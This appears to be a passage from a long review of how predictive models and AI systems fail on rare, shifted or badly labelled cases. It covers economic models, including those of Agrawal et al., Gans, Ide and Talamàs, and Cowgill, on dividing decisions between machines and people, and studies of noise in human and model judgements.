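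Below those levels, all 20 trees predicted the common outcome every time. Their model variance was therefore zero, even though they identified no rare cases. A bank that treated agreement between retrained models as a sign of reliability would have trusted them.

This result comes partly from the cut-off Dhar and Yu used, which counted a tree as predicting the rare outcome only if it put the probability above 50%. Suppose 30% of outcomes follow the pattern and the rare outcome has a base rate of 1%. By their recipe, about 31% of cases whose features point to the rare outcome have it, compared with less than 1% of other cases. A lender would find that difference extremely valuable, but a tree that had learned it perfectly would still predict "no" in every case. Dhar and Yu acknowledge that one can lower the cut-off. Their figures therefore show how models fail when their predictions are reduced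 to yes or no at 50%, and understate how much the models can learn about rare events.

People do not necessarily have the advantage when signals are weak. In NYU Stern's *Should You Trust Your Money to a Robot?* (2015), Dhar judged that machines excel at high-frequency trading, where they can learn from a great many decisions, but that long-term investors have far more insight than machines. Yet most human investors had also done poorly over the long term. Guecioueur (2023) studied contests in which investors wrote trading programs and found that behavioural biases influenced the programs' design.

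### Shortcuts and underspecification

A model can pass its held-out test for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on held-out cases from the same source but fails when conditions change. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched the category, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

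Real datasets contain many such coincidences. Image models that recognise cows on grass often fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

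Shortcuts concentrate errors in unusual cases more directly than overfitting does. A shortcut gives the right answer in typical cases, where the clue and the outcome occur together, and the wrong answer where they don't. More data from the same sources will mostly add typical cases. People have an advantage in some of these situations. Geirhos and colleagues cite studies in which an expected background helped people recognise objects faster, but its absence affected their answers much less than it affects a network's. However, this evidence is about recognising visible objects, and it may not apply to predicting a defendant's future, which nobody can see.

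Sometimes the training data clearly support a bad rule. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training images. In other cases, several rules fit the data equally well, and the data cannot show which is right. D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification, and it is one source of predictive multiplicity.

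Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first version and less than 5% in the second. A computer's forecast can depend on the value of D at which it starts searching for a fit. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

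D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. They built 1,000 formulas for predicting eye pressure, each using a different selection from groups of genetic variants that people tend to inherit together. The formulas were about equally accurate on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, but their accuracy varied far more on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the formulas' accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135, so knowing which formula did best on British participants gave almost no help in choosing one for the other group.

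Developers can detect some of these errors by training several models and comparing their predictions. If the models disagree about a case, the data probably did not determine the answer. D'Amour and colleagues note that averaging many such models is an effective way to detect unfamiliar inputs and lower the confidence of predictions about them. But models that have all learned the same shortcut will agree on the same wrong answer, so comparing them will not reveal the error.

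### Proxy outcomes and biased decisions

A model trained on the wrong outcome can make errors even in ordinary cases. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

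The cause was unequal access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that White patients are more likely to seek treatment, and so have higher costs than equally sick patients from minorities. A larger sample or a simpler model would not have helped, because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the wrong outcome. Testing it on held-out patients would not have exposed the fault either, since their label was also cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes a similar point about conventional validity checks, which cost would have passed as a reliable and well-measured outcome.

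People found this fault by comparing scores with illness across many patients. A doctor reviewing one odd-looking score at a time could have helped an individual without noticing that the whole scale was wrong. According to Chicago Booth, the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

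Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that a model trained on biased human decisions can reverse the bias, although many people assume that such a model must copy it. They consider police who search pedestrians for contraband. Officers can see suspicious behaviour that nobody records, and they are biased in that they search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion than White ones. The data show whether a person had contraband only if the police searched that person.

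In an invented example, two groups of pedestrians, A and B, look identical in the recorded data. In each group, 20% behave suspiciously, and half of those carry contraband. Of the other 80%, only 5% carry any, so the true rate in each group is 14%. Officers search members of group A only if they behave suspiciously, but are so biased against group B that they search all its members.

| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
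|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 50% | 14% |
| Contraband, if unsearched people count as having none | 10% | 14% |
| The officers' decision to search | 20% | 100% |

In the first row, the bias reverses. Officers searched only suspicious people in group A, which makes the group look dangerous, while their searches of group B give an accurate picture. A police force that followed this model would search group A and not group B. In the other two rows, the model reproduces the officers' bias. The same history of discrimination can lead to opposite results, depending on the label and on how developers treat the people with no outcome.

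Rambachan and Roth prove more generally that as bias against a group increases, predictions trained on searched people become more favourable to that group or stay the same, while predictions of the search decision become less favourable or stay the same. Their proof that the bias reverses assumes that officers act on relevant facts missing from the data and honestly record what they find. The theorem does not apply if officers plant evidence on members of one group, because the label itself is then biased. Predictions with reversed bias can also still be wrong. The first model gives every member of group A a 50% risk, including the large majority who behave normally and whose true risk is 5%.

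That error arises because developers trained the model on people the police chose to search and then applied it to everybody. Pretrial formulas have a similar problem, because courts observe missed appearances only among the defendants they release. If judges nearly always detain a certain type of defendant, the training data will contain few examples of that type, even if it is common in court.

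### When the world changes

Distribution shift can raise a formula's error in two ways. The first is a change in the mix of cases, which can raise the average error even if the formula is as accurate as before on each kind. In the earlier invented comparison of a person and a formula, a rise in the share of unusual cases from 5% to 27% would increase the formula's average error from 18.4 to 29.

The link between facts and outcomes may also change. If a court starts sending text reminders and missed appearances fall from 20% to 12%, a formula trained on earlier cases will overstate the risk of typical defendants. A judge who knows about the reminders has useful information that the formula lacks, but it applies to everyone who receives them. It makes sense to lower all the estimates, since correcting only the cases that seem special would leave most of the error in place.

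Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how model quality changes over time without retraining. They used 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, late flights and share prices, and avoided any with sudden changes. They trained four standard kinds of model on one year of data and tested them on later periods, repeating this with thousands of random start dates and gaps between training and testing. Quality declined in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

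One neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple regression model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In other combinations of model and data, the typical error stayed fairly low but the gap between good and bad results widened, which an organisation monitoring only the typical error would have missed. Vela and colleagues also found that a patient's age and sex could raise or lower a model's forecast of waiting time, depending on when they had trained the model. They tested models without maintenance, and regular retraining would prevent some of the damage. They did not test whether hospital staff or weather forecasters would have noticed the decline.

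### Do large general-purpose models avoid these faults?

Large language models learn from far more varied material than a court's or a bank's own records, so fewer types of case should be new to them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument by suggesting that a model which has memorised rare examples can also combine them to handle new mixtures of features. Some evidence suggests that scale also helps with weak signals. Arpitrage, in *Signal and Noise*, reports research in which forecasts of investment returns improved steadily with the computing power used in training. Using 25% more computing power would have raised an investor's return relative to risk by roughly 10% over three decades.

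Broad training also makes these models harder to test. A held-out test is valid only if the answers were not in the model's training data, and data drawn from much of the internet may include what happened to a share price the day after the news the model is asked to interpret. *Profit Mirage*, a study described in Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, tested trading strategies based on language models. On historical data, the strategies sometimes appeared to return thousands of per cent. On data from after the models' training had ended, the best-performing strategies lost at least half their performance, and many were statistically no better than zero.

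*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) found similar trouble in market forecasts. The models accessed through an API, a connection to the provider's servers, failed tests for such leaked answers. They were also badly calibrated: the gap between their stated confidence and actual success averaged 21 to 36 percentage points. Models trained specifically for the task were much better calibrated, with a gap of about 6 points for one of them, but their forecasts contained very little information. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by always stating the long-run average, but those forecasts would not identify unusual days.

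Markets are an especially hard test because traders quickly remove any pattern that is easy to find, so these results do not show that large models do badly where the recorded data are more informative, as they often are in medicine. In medicine, the main worry is the quality of the records. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that diagnoses used as labels may reflect a clinician's judgement or a patient's access to care more than the disease itself. It also notes that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, vary in accuracy between racial groups. A larger model trained on more of the same readings would learn this error more precisely.

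## Economic models of which cases to leave to people

An organisation that uses a predictive model must decide which cases should get its limited staff time. Several economists have modelled this choice. Their results support automating the common cases and leaving the rarest to people, but only under particular conditions.

### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) divides a decision into two tasks. Prediction means identifying the state of the world, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. Judgement, which has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, means working out what each action would be worth in that state. To decide whether to approve a suspicious payment, a bank needs both the probability of fraud and a comparison of the loss from approving a fraudulent payment with the loss from refusing an honest one.

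Their main example comes from radiology. A scan shows a mass in a patient's liver, and the doctor can order a biopsy or leave the mass alone. Software may estimate the chance of cancer at one in three, but somebody must still work out how much a biopsy would help this patient if the mass is malignant and how much harm it would do if the mass is benign.

In the model, a safe action has the same known payoff, S, in every state. A risky action pays either more (R) or less (r), and nobody knows which until someone has thought about that state. The risky action is the better one in a share v of states. Its average payoff, vR + (1 − v)r, is no higher than S, so a decision-maker who has not thought about payoffs takes the safe action. Someone who knows both the state and its payoffs takes the better action each time, for an average of

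B = vR + (1 − v)S

Thinking takes time. If each period of thought has a chance a of producing the answer, and each further period multiplies the payoff by δ, a considered decision is worth j × B, where

j = a / [1 − (1 − a)δ]

Suppose a biopsy is worth 4 in every state, and leaving the mass alone is worth 10 in half the states and −10 in the others. B is then 7. If a is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, j is 0.91, and a doctor's considered decision is worth about 6.4.

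Agrawal and colleagues then imagine many states, ordered from most to least frequent. The most frequent come up so often that people already know the right action, and developers can program a machine to take it. The machine can also identify less frequent states, but nobody has worked out the right action for them in advance, so a person decides what to do when the case arises. The machine cannot tell the rarest states apart, and the best choice in those states is the safe action. The shares in this table are invented.

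| State | Share of cases | Who decides | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, with a known right action | 70% | Machine | 7 |
| Less frequent, but identifiable | 25% | Person | 6.4 |
| Rare and indistinguishable | 5% | Machine, by default | 4 |

The overall average is about 6.7. The average would be 6.1 if the machine also applied the default to the less frequent states, so the staff add about 0.6, none of it from the rarest cases. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the most complex tasks may be "more, not less, amenable to automation", since a machine can apply a default as well as a person can.

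More thought would not help with those cases. If a puzzling scan could come from any of 50 equally likely states, a doctor might work out that leaving the mass alone would be worth 10 in one of them. That would raise the average value of leaving it alone only from 0 to 0.2, and the biopsy would still be the better choice.

Agrawal and colleagues offered the three-way split as speculation, and it depends on the assumption that a person is no better than the machine at identifying the state. But a judge who learns that a defendant has bought a one-way ticket abroad has identified the state, and that case is worth a person's time however rare it is. People can also investigate, by calling an employer or ordering another test. Their advantage in such cases comes from private information, and without it they would have to use the same default as the machine.

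The argument also requires an acceptable default action for cases where the machine cannot identify the state. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for a day, but a court has no equivalent, because detention may lead an innocent defendant to lose a job and release may endanger a victim. The machine must also detect those cases. A model that relies on a shortcut may mistake an unfamiliar case for a familiar one and never apply the default.

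Better prediction can increase the demand for people. If improved software could identify the state in three-fifths of the rarest cases, the staff's share would rise from 25% to 28%. Developers might later study how the staff handled those cases and program the answers, which would reduce the staff's share again.

### Whether only people can judge payoffs

People have a role in this model only because Agrawal and colleagues assume that machines cannot judge payoffs. In 2018 they argued that, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed environments, there was "no current way for an AI to impute a utility function". That is no longer true, because developers now train language models on people's choices between alternative answers, and in doing so fit a model of what people value.

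Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, start from the opposite assumption. In their view, the defining feature of modern AI is that it can learn from examples what nobody can write down as rules. In their main model, an AI agent can do whatever a person with the same knowledge can. Their example is the financial company Klarna, which automated more than 700 customer-service roles. Someone in such a role may have to decide whether to waive a late fee by weighing it against the customer's goodwill.

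A machine that can judge payoffs may still judge them badly. In the liver example, suppose a machine answers at once but identifies the better action in only a share c of states. Its average payoff is 10c − 3, so it improves on ordering a biopsy for everyone only if c is above 70%. To match the doctor's 6.4, it must be right about 94% of the time, but the model assumes that the doctor always reaches the right answer eventually. If the doctor is right 90% of the time, the machine needs to be right only about 85% of the time. The machine's accuracy may also fall in unfamiliar cases, because it predicts payoffs from past choices, and thin data and distribution shift affect these predictions as they do any others.

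Patients differ in how they weigh pain against risk, and a patient's own answer should count for more than a doctor's or a machine's estimate. But people can set payoffs without reviewing each case. A legislature, for example, can decide in advance for thousands of defendants how bad a missed court date is compared with a needless detention. The machine's new abilities therefore weaken the argument that people must handle the cases in between, but not the argument that people should choose the values.

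### Uneven reliability

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, considers users who cannot tell where a model is reliable. "Jagged" refers to the way AI systems can succeed at one task and fail at another that looks almost the same. Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together, and lets the correct answer wander randomly from one task to the next. The model has the correct answer at scattered points and fills in the rest by drawing straight lines between them. For a task x between known points a and b,

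expected squared error = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap of length 8, it is 0.875 at one unit from either end and 2 in the middle, while in a gap of length 2 it never exceeds 0.5. The average error over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Long gaps matter out of proportion to their number. Gans compares the model to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average for the walker is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. A walker who considers spans safe up to an average of 6 metres should refuse to cross, even though the engineer's average is within that limit.

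The same reasoning gives a rule for adopting a model. Let λ be the average number of known points per unit of length. If the points are scattered at random, the average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that averages 2/λ. Since the error is one-sixth of the gap, the average task has an error of 1/(3λ). Let T be the error at which using the model is no better than doing without it. T is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch. Someone who must use the model for everything or for nothing should adopt it only if

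T ≥ 1/(3λ)

With an average gap of 5, the average error is 1.67. A hospital that can tolerate an error of 1.2 should decline to adopt, but it would adopt if it calculated the error from the average gap alone, which gives 0.83.

This result assumes that tasks arrive evenly along the line. A court's own past cases are most closely spaced where most of its new cases will fall, so a formula trained on them may have only small gaps there. If only 10% of the walking took place on 8-metre spans, the average span walked on would be 2.6 metres. Gans's warning applies better to a general-purpose model whose users bring tasks unlike its training data, or to a formula a court has borrowed from elsewhere.

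A larger model has more known points, which in Gans's account lowers the error on some tasks and raises it on none. But if the new points are scattered like the old ones, the long gaps stay just as long relative to the average gap. Doubling the number of supports in the bridge gives spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. It therefore matters a great deal where developers add new points.

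| Change to each 10 metres of bridge | Spans (metres) | Average span | Average span underfoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| One support in the short span | 1, 1, 8 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| One support in the long span | 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| One support in each span | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

One support in the long span helps almost as much as two. A benchmark that weighted every gap equally would not reflect this, because the average span is the same wherever the extra support goes. Developers trying to improve such a score have no reason to fix the worst gap first.

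Users gain even more if they can see where the model is unreliable, because they can then use it only for tasks whose error is below T. In the next table, which follows from Gans's formulas, a perfect answer is worth 1 and doing without the model is worth 0.

| T divided by the average error | Value of using the model for every task | Value of using it only where the error is below T | Share of tasks given to the model |
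|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |

In the first row, an organisation that had to use the model for all of its tasks or none would reject it, but it would benefit from using the model for about a third of them. In the last row, the model is good enough for general use, and choosing which tasks to give it adds only 0.05. Knowing where a model fails is therefore most valuable when the model is mediocre or the stakes are high.

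Gans's model is of little use for deciding whether people should take the remaining tasks, because it sets the value of doing without the machine at zero for every task. In practice the alternative is often a person, who may also do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

Many AI systems offer a slower mode that uses more computation, which may be an alternative to human review. Gans treats this mode as a second, independent estimate with its own error, e, which lowers an initial error of v to ve/(v + e). If e is 2, an error of 8 falls to 1.6, while an error of 0.5 falls only to 0.4. The extra computation is worth paying for on tasks where the quick answer is poor. If even the slow answer is too unreliable on the hardest tasks, the user should leave those alone. The same formula applies to a human reviewer with independent evidence, and the organisation can compare the reviewer's accuracy and cost with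 those of the slow mode.

Users rarely know in advance where a model is reliable, so they have to learn this by checking its answers. Gans shows that learning is slow when tasks vary in many ways and success on one reveals little about others. Learning can also stop altogether, as when a hospital sends every scan of a certain kind to a radiologist and so gets no evidence about how the software would have done. If a new version can handle those scans, the hospital may never find out unless it tests the software on them.

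### Passing exceptions up

Many organisations already divide work by difficulty. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." They credit Luis Garicano with the first formal model of such knowledge hierarchies, in 2000. In these hierarchies, workers attempt every problem and pass those they cannot solve to a more knowledgeable colleague, called a solver. This keeps the solver's scarce time for problems that need it.

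In the version that Ide and Talamàs use, a person with knowledge z can solve a share z of problems. Each request for help takes up a fraction h of the time that a worker spends on one problem, so one solver can support

n = 1 / [h(1 − z)]

workers. If workers can solve 80% of problems and h is 0.1, one solver can support 50 of them. A solver who can handle 95% of problems raises the number solved from 40 to 47.5. Had everyone worked alone, the 51 people would have solved about 41.

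Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same knowledge. If the agents know about as much as the workers did, firms use them for routine work, and some of the people who did that work become solvers. If the agents know as much as the solvers did, the least knowledgeable people take their difficult problems to AI, and some human solvers go back to routine work. People then handle the ordinary cases and the machine handles the exceptions, which is the reverse of what advocates of human review usually propose.

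Firms or regulators may also restrict AI to giving advice, so that a person has to do the work. The least knowledgeable people tend to gain most from this, because they get help from AI without having to compete with it for jobs. A rule that keeps a person in charge of every case can therefore protect some workers, but total output is lower than when AI can also work alone.

The model ranks all knowledge on a single scale, so anyone with more knowledge can solve every problem that someone with less can. If an AI agent solves 97% of problems, a human who solves 95% can contribute nothing. Real expertise does not fit on a single scale, because a nurse who knows less medicine than the software may still notice that a patient's wristband has the wrong name.

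Passing exceptions up also works only if workers know when they are stuck, as they always do in this model. An AI agent may give a confident wrong answer instead. Suppose AI agents solve 80 of 100 problems and a human solver could solve 15 of the other 20. If the agents ask for help with only half of the problems they get wrong, the human solves 7.5 on average, and the total falls from 95 to 87.5. A more knowledgeable human could not solve the missing problems, because the agents would never send them.

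### When inconsistency helps

Noise in human judgement usually makes decisions worse, but it can also produce useful evidence. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) shows how an algorithm can learn to correct a bias in past decisions if the people who made them were inconsistent enough. If a recruiter occasionally accepts a kind of applicant they usually reject, perhaps because they are in a good mood, the algorithm can learn from how those applicants perform. It would have no such data if the recruiter always rejected them.

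Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, works through a recruiter who repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. The better type passes with probability p₁ and the weaker type with probability p₀, but the recruiter is biased towards the weaker type and picks the better one only a share q of the time. The firm's records show who received an offer, and they count everyone else as a failure, including people who never had an interview. The recorded success rates are therefore qp₁ for the better type and (1 − q)p₀ for the weaker one. An algorithm trained on these records always picks the type with the higher rate, so it chooses correctly if

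q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

Suppose that the better type passes 60% of interviews and the weaker type 30%. The threshold is then one-third.

| How often the recruiter picks the better type | Recruiter's pass rate | Recorded rate, better type | Recorded rate, weaker type | Algorithm's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 36% | 12% | 24% | 30% |
| 40% | 42% | 24% | 18% | 60% |

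In the middle row the algorithm is worse than the biased recruiter, because it applies the bias every time and removes the lucky exceptions. In the bottom row it removes the bias from the choice. The bigger the difference between the types, the less noise the algorithm needs to do this. If the two types passed 90% and 10% of interviews, the recruiter would need to pick the better type only slightly more than 10% of the time. Cowgill also points out that consistently prejudiced experts may be a poor source of training data.

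The threshold exists partly because the firm doesn't record who was interviewed. If it did, it could compare pass rates among those people and see 60% against 30%, even in the middle row. That comparison is fair only because the recruiter's whims in this model are unrelated to a candidate's ability. When people act on relevant facts that nobody records, as in the earlier example of police searches, the same comparison can mislead.

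Cowgill tested the theory at a large company that was hiring software engineers. An algorithm trained on past applications scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10% chance of a job offer. The company randomly chose about half of the 800 to interview without screening, while human screeners assessed the rest as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment. The candidates the algorithm selected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer, and 18% more likely to accept one. Those the company hired were also more productive, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

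The gains came from unconventional candidates, including people with atypical credentials, no referral or a degree from a less prestigious college. Cowgill found no group of candidates for whom the screeners' judgement was better than the algorithm's. This is evidence against the view that unusual people need a human reader, but these candidates were unusual by the recruiters' standards. They were not necessarily edge cases for the algorithm, because inconsistent screening had put people like them into the training data. The experiment is weaker evidence about applicants unlike anyone the company had interviewed before.

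Once a firm follows its algorithm every time, the accidental experiments created by inconsistent human decisions stop, and the firm may fail to notice when the best kind of applicant changes. That is not a reason to keep decisions inconsistent, because, as Cowgill notes, deliberate experiments produce the same kind of evidence far more efficiently than human moods do. For example, a firm could interview a small random sample of the applicants its algorithm rejects.

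A different argument for noise concerns advice. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, simulated four officers who wander among 1,000 people and decide whom to detain. An officer starts with a belief z, between 0 and 1, that a person is guilty, and advice changes it to

z^β + ε

The officer detains the person if the result is at least 0.5. Advice with β below 1 is biased towards detention. The random error ε lies between −c and c. It varies when the advice comes from a human colleague and is zero when it comes from an algorithm, which the simulation assumes to be perfectly consistent. The simulation therefore compares a consistent adviser with a noisy one that has the same bias.

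Noise weakened the effect of the bias. If officers' initial beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, neutral advice leads them to detain half the people they meet. Under the formula, that share rises to 75% with consistent advice at β = 0.5, but only to 67% with equally biased advice that has the most noise in the simulation (c = 0.5). Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied therefore recommend noisier human advice where an organisation cannot test an algorithm properly.

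Whether fewer detentions are an improvement depends on how many of the people are guilty. The officers' beliefs in the simulation are random draws unrelated to guilt, so noise reduces both correct and mistaken detentions. In the simulated population, 90% of people are guilty, so the fall in the detention rate from 75% to 67% would reduce the share of correct decisions from 70% to 63%. If only 10% were guilty, the same fall would raise that share from 30% to 37%.

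Noise is also an arbitrary way to limit the damage. An officer with a belief of 0.3 always detains on the consistent advice but only about 55% of the time on the noisy advice, so one person may be detained and another who looks identical released. Consistent advice with a weaker bias (a β of about 0.63) would produce the same overall detention rate of 67% and lead to the same decision for both people.

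## Repeated-judgement studies: how inconsistent people and machines are

Kahneman's case for replacing people with formulas rests on the claims that people's judgements of the same case vary a great deal and that a formula's do not vary at all. Studies that repeat a judgement and compare the answers support the first claim. The second holds for a finished formula, but not for the process of training one or for language models.

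### Noise audits

A noise audit can compare several professionals' independent assessments of the same file, or two assessments of it by one professional. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), an article that preceded the book, describes audits of the first kind at two financial companies. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 employees at one company and 50 at the other spent half a day putting a dollar value on two to four files each. Nobody told them the study was about consistency. For each pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two. For example, valuations of $600 and $1,000 differ by $400, which is 50% of their $800 average. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the average was 48% at one company and 60% at the other. Employees with at least five years' experience disagreed about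 as much as the rest.

The book's best-known figure comes from insurance underwriters who set premiums for the same five invented customers. The median difference between two underwriters' premiums was 55%, about five times what most underwriters and executives had expected. If two quotes average $10,000, a 55% difference means one underwriter charges $7,250 and the other $12,750 for the same customer.

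Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also describe a study in which 208 judges recommended sentences for the same 16 invented cases. All the judges agreed on imprisonment in only three cases. In one case the average recommendation was 1.1 years and the longest was 15 years, although the most extreme of 208 answers is a poor measure of typical disagreement. In another of the book's examples, two psychiatrists independently diagnosed 426 hospital patients and agreed on the illness only half the time.

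Professionals also judge the same case differently on different occasions. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues report that when pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61. If the two sets of ratings were equally spread and their errors unrelated, about 39% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the two readings.

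These studies show that disagreement is common, but they provide little evidence about unusual cases. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues advise companies to choose files that cover the problems their staff typically meet. Even among such files, the average difference at the first company ranged from 34% to 62%, so an organisation cannot assume that a figure for routine work applies to its most unusual cases. It would have to audit those separately.

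### Three parts of noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call differences in judges' general severity level noise. Stable pattern noise is a lasting difference in how judges treat particular kinds of case, as when a lenient judge is severe with repeat offenders. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's decisions from one time to another, because of mood, weather or anything else that has nothing to do with the case. Their squares add up:

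noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

In this invented example, two judges sentence the same burglar and the same fraudster on two occasions each.

| | Burglary (years) | Fraud (years) | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1, then 3 | 7, then 9 | 5 |
| Judge B | 7, then 9 | 5, then 7 | 7 |

Each judge's average is 1 year from the overall average of 6, so level noise is 1. Each sentence is 1 year from that judge's average for the crime, so occasion noise is also 1. The rest is stable pattern noise. Judge A is 1 year more lenient than average overall, so the expected sentences are 4 years for burglary, where the average is 5, and 6 years for fraud, where the average is 7. Judge A actually averages 2 for burglary and 8 for fraud. Judge B's averages also differ from the expected sentences by 2 years, in the opposite directions, so stable pattern noise is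 2. Total noise² is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, which equals the mean squared distance of the eight sentences from the average for their crime.

Comparing only the judges' averages would reveal a two-year gap but miss the six-year gap in burglary sentences and the fact that the judge who seems lenient is harsher on fraud. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein tentatively conclude that stable pattern noise is usually the largest of the three parts and occasion noise often the smallest, though they expect level noise to dominate in asylum cases.

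### When disagreement reflects knowledge

Stable pattern noise is also the kind of noise professionals are most likely to defend. Vasant Dhar, reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, acknowledges the objection that such variation may reflect an ability to tailor judgements to the case, but replies that it still makes the outcome less certain. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) add that differences between people's judgements can carry valuable information about their background knowledge, experience and moral views.

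This objection only partly applies to an audit. Everyone reads the same file, so nobody has private information about the case, although one judge may still understand the facts better than another. But the file leaves out whatever a judge might learn in a courtroom, so an audit cannot measure how much of the disagreement in real cases comes from such information. Dhar also doubts that audits will work as well in courts as in insurance, because it is harder to establish that two crimes are the same than that two insurance applications are.

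Researchers can separate knowledge from noise more directly by checking outcomes. In the earlier example, where 20% of the group miss court, a judge who rated half the defendants at 30% and half at 10% for irrelevant reasons did worse than a formula that gave everyone 20%. If 30% of the first half and 10% of the second had missed court, the ratings would have reflected knowledge, and the judge's average Brier score would have been 0.15, better than the formula's 0.16. Showing the judge the same files again would also help, because a judgement that changes when the file has not cannot reflect a settled insight into the case.

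Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 643 online participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments and then review their estimates. Some participants reviewed pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people. Their final estimates were closer to one another and to the real prices than those of participants who reviewed their estimates one at a time. This is some evidence that the original disagreements did not mainly reflect knowledge, because if they had, a review focused on them should not have improved accuracy. However, the participants were not professional appraisers, and disagreements among experts may reflect more knowledge, which such a review could remove.

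Outcomes cannot settle every disagreement, because two judges may predict the same risk and still differ over how much risk justifies detention. The way a question is asked can also create disagreement. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate real differences in how people interpret a case from lapses of attention and from the effect of having to choose one answer when several seem reasonable. Suppose that 20% of raters consider a comment toxic, 20% consider it harmless, and 60% find either label defensible. If each rater must choose one label, the share of "toxic" ratings could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on what the last group picks, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable would show how many accept both.

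### What changes when developers retrain a model

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested how much retraining a model can change its prediction for one person. They trained 100 models by the same method on different random samples from COMPAS, a much-studied dataset on reoffending. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend, but their predictions for another person were split.

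Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models produced by the same training process agree about a person. If B₁ of B models predict reoffending and B₀ do not,

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

The probability that two models picked at random from 100 agree is 1 if all the models agree, 0.82 if ten dissent and about 0.5, the lowest possible value, if they split evenly. The same formula works for people. If 60 of 100 judges would detain a defendant, two judges picked at random would agree about 52% of the time.

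When Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests, which each combine many decision trees, about half the people in the COMPAS test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority about each of them. For nearly a quarter of the people, self-consistency was close to 0.5, so their predictions were essentially arbitrary.

Average accuracy does not reveal such disagreements. In another invented example, a court has records on 100 defendants. Model A predicts that anyone who has missed a court date before will miss the next one, and Model B predicts the same for anyone with a pending charge.

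| Defendants | Number | Missed court | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier missed date and pending charge | 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Earlier missed date only | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pending charge only | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
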